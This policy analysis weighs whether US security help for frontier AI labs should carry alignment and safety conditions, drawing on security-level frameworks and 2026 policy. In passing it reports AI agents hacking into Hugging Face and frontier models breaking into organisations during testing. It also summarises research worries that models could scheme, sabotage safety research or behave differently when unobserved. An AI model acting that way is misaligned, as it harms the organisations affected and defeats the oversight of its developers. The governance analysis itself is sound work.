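# Tying public security support for AI labs to alignment and safety commitments

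## What public security support for AI labs is, and what conditions could be attached

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop some of the most capable AI models of their time. A lab's most sensitive asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. This gives spies and thieves good reason to steal them, and researchers and officials in the United States have proposed that the government help labs protect the weights.

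Public security support means money, secure sites, threat intelligence, staff vetting or attack testing that a government gives a lab to protect its models and systems. The government can attach conditions to this support, but people disagree about which ones. Some would require only that the lab guard its models well. Others would add broader safety duties, including work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. A middle position would add safety duties only where a safety failure would also be a security failure. Few writers have addressed this exact question, so much of the argument comes from proposals on related matters such as data-centre protection and federal procurement.

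### Why a lab may protect its models less than the public would want

A lab whose model weights are copied can keep selling access to the model, so it suffers mainly if the thief starts to compete for its customers. Other people may lose far more. A hostile state could use the stolen model to find weaknesses in hospital networks or power grids, and the lab would pay for little of the resulting damage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field that draws on more than 20 experts, bases much of its case for public help on this gap between the lab's losses and society's. It argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while the benefit of a lower national-security risk spreads across society.

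Suppose, for illustration, that a security measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, the measure saves the lab $600 million on average, so a lab that considers only its own finances will reject it. If the same theft would cost everyone else $90 billion, the measure also saves them $5.4 billion on average, for a net gain of $4 billion to the country as a whole. A government could get the measure adopted by paying the lab at least $1.4 billion, the part of the cost that the lab's own savings do not cover.

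The same point holds in general. Let *s* be what the lab spends on security, *p(s)* the chance of theft at that level of spending, *L* the lab's loss from a theft and *E* everyone else's loss. The lab wants to minimise *s + p(s)L*, while the public would want it to minimise *s + p(s)(L + E)*. If each extra dollar lowers the chance of theft, but by less than the dollar before, the public's sum is lowest at a higher level of spending than the lab's.

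Competition further discourages labs from tightening security. Networks with no internet connection and strict limits on who can access the model weights slow researchers down, so a lab that adopts them alone falls behind rivals that do not. Each lab may therefore refuse to go first, even if all of them would accept the delay together. Gekker and colleagues raise this worry too, and one of their remedies is a baseline of security rules for every lab.

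The size of the shortfall depends on *E*, which nobody has measured. Weights are worth billions to the lab itself, so it already has a considerable private motive to guard them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They report that the bodies behind these regimes created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. This is evidence of what regulators believed, but it does not prove that AI labs underspend on security. Mitch and colleagues accept that a reader who is less worried about AI's risks could reasonably prefer voluntary arrangements.

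### The five security levels

The argument for public help is strongest at the top of a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab's defences could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target or take whatever opening they find.
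- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as an employee who copies files for a buyer.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of the world's leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5 stops those same agencies when they have made the lab a top priority.

The step from SL4 to SL5 is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt at a detailed standard for the highest level, describes the attacker as an institution with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. Labs do not publish their own levels, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

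Gekker and colleagues estimate that, with private money, a lab can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They estimate that SL5 takes at least five years and needs active help from national-security agencies. These estimates are specialists' judgements rather than costings. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from the recommendations. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers for that reason.

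If the estimates are roughly right, a government that pays for SL3 is mostly paying for protection that labs could buy for themselves. Its help and its bargaining position matter most as labs work toward SL5. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, has proposed a national sprint to SL5 in an essay for the think tank IFP.

### What a government can supply, and what only a government can

Money is the most obvious form of support. A government can pay for security work directly, cut a lab's taxes, share the cost of research, or promise to buy from the lab once it reaches a set level of protection. Money is also the least distinctive form of support because investors can provide it too, although they have little reason to pay for benefits that go to other people.

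A company can build a data centre with fences and guards, but it cannot place the site under classified protections or run counterintelligence against foreign agents who try to get hired there. For government help with secure sites, Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories, since they already guard nuclear materials and related secrets.

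Labs can buy commercial threat intelligence on hacking groups, but only the state can share what its own spies have learned about a foreign intelligence service's plans. It can share this only with people it has cleared.

Government vetting goes further than the background checks that most technology companies buy, which cover criminal records and past employment. A clearance investigation covers the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, social media and sometimes mental health treatment, and it may include a polygraph. Applicants who give false answers can face legal consequences. Gekker and colleagues cite two cases to show why labs might want this vetting. In one, a court convicted an engineer who had taken AI trade secrets from Google, his employer at the time, to benefit China. In the other, North Korean operatives took American IT jobs under stolen identities.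 Gekker and colleagues also suggest a lighter option, in which the government checks only for links to foreign intelligence and grants no formal clearance.

Private firms already sell attack testing, in which testers try to break into a lab's systems. Government agencies can add attack methods that outsiders would struggle to reproduce, but they must keep those methods secret, which limits how much they can tell the lab about how they got in.

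A rich lab can avoid duties attached to a government subsidy by raising money from investors who attach none. But a lab that wants SL5 can get security clearances and classified warnings only from the government, so it can't avoid duties attached to those by going elsewhere.

### How a condition works, and how it differs from a law

A condition is a duty that a lab takes on only because it accepts the support. Where the duty sits depends on the kind of support:

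- In a grant, the agreement lists the duty, and the agency usually pays in instalments so that it can withhold the next one or reclaim the last.
- In a contract, the duty is a clause, and a breach lets the government withhold payment or end the contract.
- In a lease, the duty is a term of occupancy. Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 took this route when it offered federal land for AI data centres on terms. A tenant that has built a data centre on the site has a great deal to lose.
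- In a tax credit, Congress writes the duty into the rules of eligibility, and the tax authority refuses or takes back the credit if the company falls short. Officials have little room to bargain, and a change to the duty generally needs another act of Congress.

Intelligence briefings and vetting usually rest on something looser, such as a memorandum of understanding, and the sanction is that the agency stops.

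Governments can also impose requirements by law, without offering support in exchange. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier AI models, whether or not the developer has ever taken public help. It is the first such state requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Mitch and colleagues compare legislation with federal purchasing conditions as ways to impose security rules. Legislation can cover every high-risk developer and set the strictest standards, at the greatest cost to industry. Purchasing conditions reach only the firms that choose to sell to the government, and conditions that are too strict would drive those firms away. The researchers rate legislation high on both security and likely compliance, purchasing conditions medium on both, and voluntary collaboration without enforceable standards low on both. These ratings are their own judgement,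 informed by the seven case studies and by interviews.

Stricter conditions can require larger payments. In the earlier example, the lab needs at least $1.4 billion before it will adopt the $2 billion measure. If the government adds a duty that costs the lab $500 million, the payment has to rise to $1.9 billion. Otherwise the lab declines, and the public loses both the protection against theft and the duty. A duty that the lab already fulfils costs it nothing to accept but changes nothing. The useful measure is additionality, the part of a required activity that the lab would not have done without the condition. Labs will want payment for that part.

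### Security conditions and safety conditions

The simplest condition is that a lab meet a security standard in return for security support. One proposal from Gekker and colleagues is that governments tie purchases to verified security levels. A government would promise to buy a lab's services, or to pay a set sum, once the lab reached SL4 or SL5. Independent testers would attack the lab's systems to check them against a written specification, and the government would pay if the lab passed. Payment would stop if a later test found that the lab's defences no longer met the specification.

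Congress has already written a condition of this sort into defence purchasing. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework covers source code, model weights, and the methods and data used to develop a model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The requirement does not apply to labs that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

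Three other conditions are in dispute, and they ask for something beyond protection against theft:

- The lab must follow a safety framework, its own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The government could accept whatever policy the lab has written or set a minimum content.
- The lab must protect whistleblowers, for example by promising not to punish employees who report a danger to a regulator and not to silence them through confidentiality agreements.
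- The lab must spend on alignment research, perhaps a fixed share of its research budget or of the support that it receives.

Under a pure security condition, the support and the lab's obligation both concern security, and a tester can check compliance by trying to break in. Compliance with the three safety conditions is harder to verify, because someone has to judge whether a lab followed its framework or whether a project counts as alignment research. The line between security and safety conditions is also less clear than the list suggests. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protections in a regime aimed only at security, as one way for inspectors to learn that a lab has broken the rules.

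### What the United States has in place as of December 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cyber agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may join a voluntary framework, under which they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3 rules out reading its provisions as creating a mandatory licence for new models.

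The order provides no money to protect labs. Its closest provision is an instruction to look for existing grant money for applicants who build AI tools that find software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and places it within a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety towards protecting AI from outside threats. Participation offers labs closer security cooperation with federal agencies, but exposes them to more probing questions about how they build and train their models. Participation is voluntary, but the same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

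The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House still had not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so the public does not know what participating labs agree to or what they get.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, comes much closer to public security support. Trump signed it three days after the order. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that agencies must guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the Pentagon,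 the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies were to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships would cover threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting, joint research, and the physical and cyber security of data centres. These are most of the forms of support listed above, apart from direct funding.

The memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the government's main tester of frontier models. The Biden administration founded this body as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as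 White House pivots toward safety* reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreements, the centre evaluates models before and after release and does related research. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that labs also supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing, that the centre can test in classified settings, and that it had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then. The labs provide most of what is exchanged. In return they get assessments of their models, but no protection for their weights.

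Someone would have to check any safety condition, and CAISSI would be the obvious candidate, but it is small. An Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The AP's version for American readers, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), leads with a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

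New money for labs would have to come from Congress. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that lawmakers had not settled the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 or the Pentagon's funding, so any provisions on AI labs in the House and Senate drafts are not yet law. The administration asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but the government, not the labs, would own it.

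No American programme with published terms ties security support to alignment work. Two existing texts come close. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is in effect an alignment requirement, but it attaches no such requirement to its help with data-centre security. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, hire outside auditors, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. These promises are voluntary, and no grant, lease or clearance depends on whether the companies keep them.

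## The case for limiting the support to national-security aims

Some people who want the government to protect AI labs would ask only for security in return. A lab that accepted secure sites or attack testing would have to meet security standards, while general law and its own judgement would still govern the rest of its conduct.

No official, lab or analyst appears to have explicitly claimed in print that security support should carry no safety conditions. A few proposals set security duties and leave out safety duties, mostly without explaining why. Anyone defending the position has to build the case from those proposals and from writing on related questions.

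### Proposals that ask only for security

The most detailed plan comes from Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It would have the White House coordinate the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy and other agencies for two to three years, on five areas of work:

- **Software.** The NSA would pass on its methods for auditing code to the labs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that software behaves as specified.
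- **Hardware.** Agencies would release anti-tamper technology, some of which they have so far kept from industry, and would trace chips and components from factory to data centre.
- **People.** The federal cybersecurity agency CISA would develop screening for staff who can reach sensitive systems. This might need exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo points to the nuclear industry as a precedent.
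- **Facilities.** The government would build data centres that can withstand the most capable states.
- **Security operations.** Every three months the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of insiders. Intelligence agencies would also warn labs of foreign plots.

The facilities would cost the most. After a feasibility study, the Pentagon or the Department of Energy would fund small pilot sites that run finished models but do not carry out the main training. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turns out, after training, to need protection. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them through partnerships like those that run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

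Nevo calls the aim "optionality". The country would have the tools for SL5 ready and could decide later whether to require their use, pay for it or leave it to the labs. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them right away.

The plan therefore sets few duties, and all of them concern security. For example, labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly after an attack test, and only vetted people could enter the secure sites. Nevo sets no duties on alignment, whistleblowing or research spending. Lab staff could report suspicious activity or threats through a dedicated channel, but it is meant to catch spies and would give no new protection to an employee worried about a reckless product launch. As landlord of the secure sites, the government could require much more of the labs.

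Gekker and colleagues also focus only on security in their chapter on public-private partnerships. They suggest that governments could tie purchases to verified security levels, make market access depend on meeting security targets, and shield labs from liability if they follow verified good practice. Independent auditors would oversee the partnership, perhaps under a joint board of government and industry.

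This chapter's method limits what we can conclude from it. More than 20 experts contributed to the agenda, but the researchers interviewed only five at the outset, out of 30 they had invited. Those interviews helped produce a list of about 60 possible projects, which 14 people then discussed and scored at a workshop. Seven more experts rated how hard each project would be. Partnerships came sixth for importance and missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The experts ranked topics, and individual authors wrote the chapters afterwards, so the workshop participants did not vote on the choice of security-only terms.

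The authors' commercial interests give none of them an obvious motive to keep alignment out of the deal. Those who work for the security firm Irregular disclose that some of the recommendations, including public-private partnerships, could expand its market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up whose products detect misaligned behaviour in AI agents, and which might well gain if alignment were included. These interests are still a reason for caution about whether governments should spend more on security.

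### Stolen weights are dangerous however careful the lab was

A lab's safety framework does not bind a thief who copies the model's weights. The thief can run the model without the lab's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Alignment in the lab's sense also offers little protection, because a model aligned to do what its users intend would do what the thief intends.

The public needs protection from the theft of AI models at careful and careless labs alike. If a careless lab refuses the safety terms and so gets no help with security, it remains careless and its models are also easy to steal.

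Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 threat as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks argues that labs resemble private nuclear facilities more than pharmaceutical firms, and that disclosure rules and after-the-fact oversight cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls lab security a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

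It is harder to say how much theft has already happened. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that lab insiders said states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but the insiders are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check this. The public cases are narrower. Besides the former Google engineer convicted over trade secrets, Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October who was accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Both cases concern information about a company's work rather than model weights.

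The best objection is that a model nobody can steal may still be dangerous. Labs connect their models to tools, customers and the internet, and a misaligned model can do harm through those connections even if its weights are secure. This has already happened on a small scale. Mint also recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* refers to a series of cases in which frontier models broke into organisations, including governments, during testing. None of these incidents involved theft, so perfect protection of the weights would not by itself have prevented them.

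Harris and Harris, who are among the strongest advocates of security, want a secretive, government-backed project to build superintelligence, but they still warn that a military capability built on AI is "useless if it behaves unpredictably". Paying for a lab's security could also make matters worse, because the lab may spend the savings on building a more capable model that it does not know how to control.

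A defender can accept all of this and reply that it is an argument for safety rules, which a legislature can impose on every lab whether or not the lab wants help with security. The strength of that reply depends on how likely such rules are to pass. Illinois has its audit law, but Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in his September speech to the UN General Assembly.

### One instrument, one aim

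The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many policy instruments. If officials have two targets and only one instrument, adjusting it to hit one target will tend to make them miss the other. For AI labs, this suggests one programme to stop theft and a separate one for alignment.

IFP's advice to the government limits support in this way, although IFP does not present the limit as a principle. In a submission on the federal AI Action Plan, IFP (2025) proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and power supply for giant data centres and "tie federal assistance to security requirements". The submission lists no safety duties for the firms that build there. IFP did want public money for interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, but through prizes and promises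 to buy successful techniques. Anyone could compete for those, including university researchers.

The difficulty of enforcing safety duties strengthens the argument. Take the lab in the earlier example, whose $2 billion security measure brings the country a net gain of $4 billion. The government pays it $1.9 billion to adopt the measure and carry out a safety duty, but the lab adopts the measure and neglects the duty. If officials stop paying, the lab may drop the measure, and the country would lose the $4 billion. Stopping makes sense only if it would get the lab to carry out a safety duty worth more than that. The lab can work this out too, so the threat of losing the money may not deter it. When a lab breaks a security condition, by contrast, the protection is already gone, so officials lose little by stopping the money.

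Other groups may also want to add terms. Labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it only to labs that regularly publish the weights of capable models, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The policy may have merit, but its aim is competition with Chinese developers, and officials who accept alignment terms will find it hard to refuse this one. Critics of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, made a similar complaint about the childcare plans that officials requested from applicants.

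Tinbergen's rule, though, only sets a minimum number of instruments. It does not forbid attaching two duties to one programme, and public security support already consists of several instruments. Officials could share intelligence warnings with every lab unconditionally and attach safety terms only to cash. They could then punish a breach by withholding one instalment instead of ending the whole arrangement.

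This position also faces an economic objection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that both the security and the safety of very powerful AI may be beyond the private sector, and that this is a reason for more state involvement. Public help against theft is justified because the lab would bear only part of the losses, and the same is true of accidents. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for security should explain which instrument will deal with safety, and when.

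### What extra duties cost in time

Security work is slow even without alignment and safety commitments attached. Harris and Harris point out that essential infrastructure has lead times of years and that a lab cannot add security at the end. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), SL4 and SL5 would demand "wrenching cultural changes", which companies are unlikely to make unless the government requires and helps both them and their competitors to do so. A lab already overhauling its offices, networks and hiring has limited patience for further demands.

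The cost of delay can be roughly estimated, again with invented numbers. Suppose the 10% and 4% in the earlier example are the yearly chances of a theft without and with the security measure, and a theft would cost the lab and everyone else $100 billion in total. The measure would then prevent $6 billion of expected losses a year, or $500 million a month. Delaying it for three months to negotiate safety terms would cost $1.5 billion, so the terms would need to be worth at least that much.

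Some terms could take much longer than three months to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers and found that the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors it depends on mostly do not exist yet. A government that insisted on such terms now would have to wait until they exist or sign a vague clause.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has come as close as any official to making the delay argument. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports his view that the US leads China by six to nine months at most, so "every month counts". He was talking about the AI race in general, not security support. The same article estimates the gap at six and a half months and attributes much of China's progress to American chips, so readers worried about the lead might care more about chip exports than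 about the wording of a security contract.

Delay is a weak objection to duties that a lab can take on almost immediately. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for building up governments' capacity to regulate AI, lists whistleblower protection among the steps that governments can take soon without significant barriers to innovation. A promise not to punish employees who report dangers requires no new research. A lab can start spending on alignment while contractors are still building its secure facilities. Officials could also sign the security terms first and let the safety terms take effect a year or two later. The objection is stronger against any duty that depends on measuring how dangerous a model is.

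### Support from people who disagree about AI risk

People want labs to be secure for different reasons. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, bases its case on America's lead over China. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, told Fox News Digital that "we have to put national security at the top", as Mint reports. Nevo's own case for the sprint is that the economy and the military increasingly depend on AI, so a senator who dismisses the risk of misalignment could still vote for it.

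A programme that takes at least five years needs broad support. Gekker and colleagues warn that changes of political leadership and shifting budgets threaten continuity, and ask for bipartisan support and multi-year funding. The parties to the deal disagree about whether AI might escape human control, and they can all sign because the deal does not address the question. Adding alignment terms would make every renewal a vote on it.

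This agreement is easy to overrate. Mint describes Kremer's concern as partly about the foreign nationals whom AI companies employ, and Harris and Harris believe that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. Strict vetting would split the coalition even if alignment were never raised. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, agrees that the security risks are real but fears that frontier AI could end up "in the hands of the intelligence community or capricious political appointees".

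No one has shown that safety terms would lose votes, either. The evidence consists of articles and interviews, and some of the same people also want safety measures. Humans First, for example, campaigns for safety protocols. Six large technology companies promised in September's White House Accord to monitor the alignment of their models, which suggests that the subject is less divisive than when Nevo wrote.

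### Whether security agencies can judge alignment

The NSA can check whether a lab's defences work by having its testers try to break in. Alignment has no comparable test, because a model that behaves well under examination may behave differently once it has more freedom, and experts in network intrusion have no special ability to tell whether it will.

CAISI is closer to having the right skills, but it is poorly placed to do the job, and not only for lack of money. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Safety conditions signed today would be overseen either by agencies that lack the expertise or by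 a centre without a permanent head. Leicht also worries that intelligence agencies that ruled on alignment would gain more power over the labs and use it largely in secret.

A government's limited capacity to assess alignment and safety is a matter of budgets and staffing, which it can change. The construction that Nevo proposes would cost tens of billions of dollars. Adding $20 million, a tenth of one per cent of a $20 billion programme, to CAISSI's annual $10 million would triple its budget. Governments can also bring security and safety experts together. Britain has told its National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute to work together on containing incidents caused by AI agents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have American defence, intelligence, energy and health agencies agree a common hazard scale within six months, with loss of control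 as one of the hazards. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can already constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The argument about competence is also weaker against a whistleblower clause than against the other two disputed duties, safety frameworks and research spending. Officials would need technical judgement to oversee those two, but a court can decide whether a lab sacked an employee for reporting a danger without judging whether the model was aligned.

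## The case for tying the support to safety commitments

A government could require a lab to accept safety duties, as well as good security, before vetting its staff or guarding its data centre. These duties might include following a safety framework, protecting employees who report dangers, or paying for alignment research. Nobody appears to have proposed the whole exchange in print, though several researchers have come close. The case for it combines their work with more general arguments about public money, secrecy, technological leads and bargaining.

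### A return on public money

Taxpayers would pay for secure data centres, and an NSA team that spends a month testing a lab's network can't spend that month helping a power company. Yet much of the benefit would go to the lab's owners, whose weights are worth billions. When a recipient could afford at least some of the protection itself, the government should help only if the public gets something it would otherwise lack. Safer models would qualify, because a lab bears only part of the losses from an accident, as it does with theft, and so has too little incentive to prevent one. Officials should therefore make safety commitments a condition of the support.

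Frontier labs can raise money. In 2024, Haydn Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies and investors were already willing to put tens of billions of dollars into frontier AI because they expected a clear financial return.

How much a government can ask of a lab in return for support depends on how generous the support is. In the earlier example, the lab will adopt the $2 billion security measure if it is paid $1.4 billion. Officials who cannot see the lab's accounts might pay the full $2 billion, leaving the lab $600 million better off. The lab could then carry out a safety duty that costs $500 million and still be $100 million better off. If officials had bargained the payment down to $1.4 billion, they would have to pay extra for the duty. The case for tying support to safety commitments is therefore strongest when the government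 would otherwise overpay, or when its help is worth far more to the lab than it costs to give, as with a warning about a spy.

A defender of security-only terms can answer that the public already gets a return, since in the same example the measure saves everyone outside the lab $5.4 billion on average. That is a good reason to go ahead with the deal even if the lab refuses every safety duty, but it doesn't show that officials should never ask for one.

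The nearest precedent is a proposal about ordinary government purchasing. In a July 2023 comment, CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, recommended that the federal government require AI and cloud companies to follow good practice on frontier models as a condition of government contracts. The practices included risk assessments before training and release, independent internal audits and strong cybersecurity, so the same contract would cover both safety and security. However, contractors are paid for a service, and CNAS did not propose similar conditions on government help with protecting model weights.

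### What outsiders lose when a lab closes its doors

Tighter security hides a lab's work from honest outsiders as well as thieves. Fewer employees see the most capable models, and at a classified site anyone who describes what happens inside may face prosecution. The public currently learns about dangerous models from customers who see them misbehave, researchers who test them and employees who talk. If the government helps cut off those sources, it ought to arrange substitutes, such as reports to officials and a safe way for employees to raise concerns.

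In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters most for models that the public never sees. The team, based mainly at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studies internal deployment, meaning the use of an AI system only within the company that built it. They expect labs to do more of this, because a lab can use its best model to speed up its own research without giving rivals a chance to learn from it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found little public evidence about internal use, and this lack of evidence is part of their argument.

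They worry in particular that a model could hide goals its developers never intended, which researchers call scheming, and sabotage safety research or plant flaws in later models. They also worry that a company could gain enormous economic or political power before anyone outside it noticed.

They accept a good deal of secrecy. They suggest that a lab reach at least SL4 by the time its internal models can replace a top AI researcher, and they would tell the general public only the outlines, partly to avoid speeding up the race. Cleared staff and selected government agencies would learn much more, including test results, each system's capabilities and the rules on who may use it. Stix and colleagues add that the government may need to tailor its protection to what a lab's internal models can do. If so, the officials who guard the models need some of this information to do their job.

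Officials may also want secrecy. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, notes that the government might prefer to keep rivals guessing about what frontier models can do, at least for a time. It warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and prevent civil society from responding. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems with few rules and little transparency.

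This argument grows stronger as the security level rises. A lab at SL3 need not hide much, because it can lock up its weights and still publish its test results. Competition would make labs more secretive even without government help, so officials are responsible for only part of the loss of openness. The argument gives a good reason to require reporting and whistleblower protection, but hardly any reason to require spending on alignment research.

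### Spending part of a secure lead

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while without losing first place. Theft of its model weights can suddenly erase that lead, so protecting the weights also protects the time in which the lab could test its models and fix any problems. Belfield makes a similar argument for a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues that such a project would have a clear lead, which would reduce the pressure to race and leave proper time for security and safety. In his argument, the lead comes from control over chips and talent rather than from guarding weights, so it supports only part of the case for attaching conditions to security support.

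Suppose a lab has a lead of *L* months and spends *x* of them on extra safety work. Let *S(x)* be the public value of that work and *C(L − x)* the public value of the remaining lead. The best *x* maximizes *S(x) + C(L − x)*. If each added month of safety work or lead is worth less than the one before, the lab should spend some of its lead on safety work whenever the first month of that work is worth more than the last month of lead.

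Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a six-month lead and a new model with a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion accident. One month of extra testing lowers the chance to 3%, and a second month lowers it to 2.5%. The first month prevents $2 billion in expected losses and the second prevents $500 million. If each month of lead is worth $1 billion to the country, the lab should test for one month and keep the other five months of its lead.

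Without a requirement, the lab might skip even that month, because it would lose the time, while other people would bear most of the harm from an accident. It also has American competitors, and protection from Chinese spies gives it no extra time against them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem, in which no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. A government could slow them all together by putting the same duty in every lab's support agreement.

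*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), describes a version of such a duty. If labs' use of AI to do AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff into making that research safer or spreading existing AI more widely. Security support could be one of those incentives.

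This argument is weakest on the size of the lead. If the lead is only a few weeks, keeping it may be worth more than any testing, and officials may overestimate or underestimate it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She would separate the analysts who track China from the people building the technology, because builders gain from exaggerating the threat. Labs also sometimes slow down without being required to. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents hacked into Hugging Face. A condition would therefore add only the delays that labs would not choose themselves.

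### Asking before the help begins

Before a government builds a secure site, it can refuse a lab's terms and lose only the deal. Once the lab has moved in, withdrawing the guards would expose the models the government set out to protect. The lab knows this, so the government loses bargaining power as soon as it commits to the support. It should therefore get the lab's safety commitments first.

Officials could require the lab to meet its commitments before it receives support, so that they do not have to rely on a threat the lab would not believe. The lab would publish its safety framework, rewrite its confidentiality agreements and hire an auditor before officials granted the first security clearance. If the terms included several years of alignment research, the lab could pay the money for that research into an independent fund at the start.

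Most evidence on the government's bargaining power with AI labs comes from its testing programme. The technology news site The Next Web argues that officials' leverage over voluntary testing depends on a credible threat of legislation, and that the administration's preference for light regulation weakens that threat. Clearances and classified warnings would give officials something to offer labs in return for safety commitments, even if Congress did nothing.

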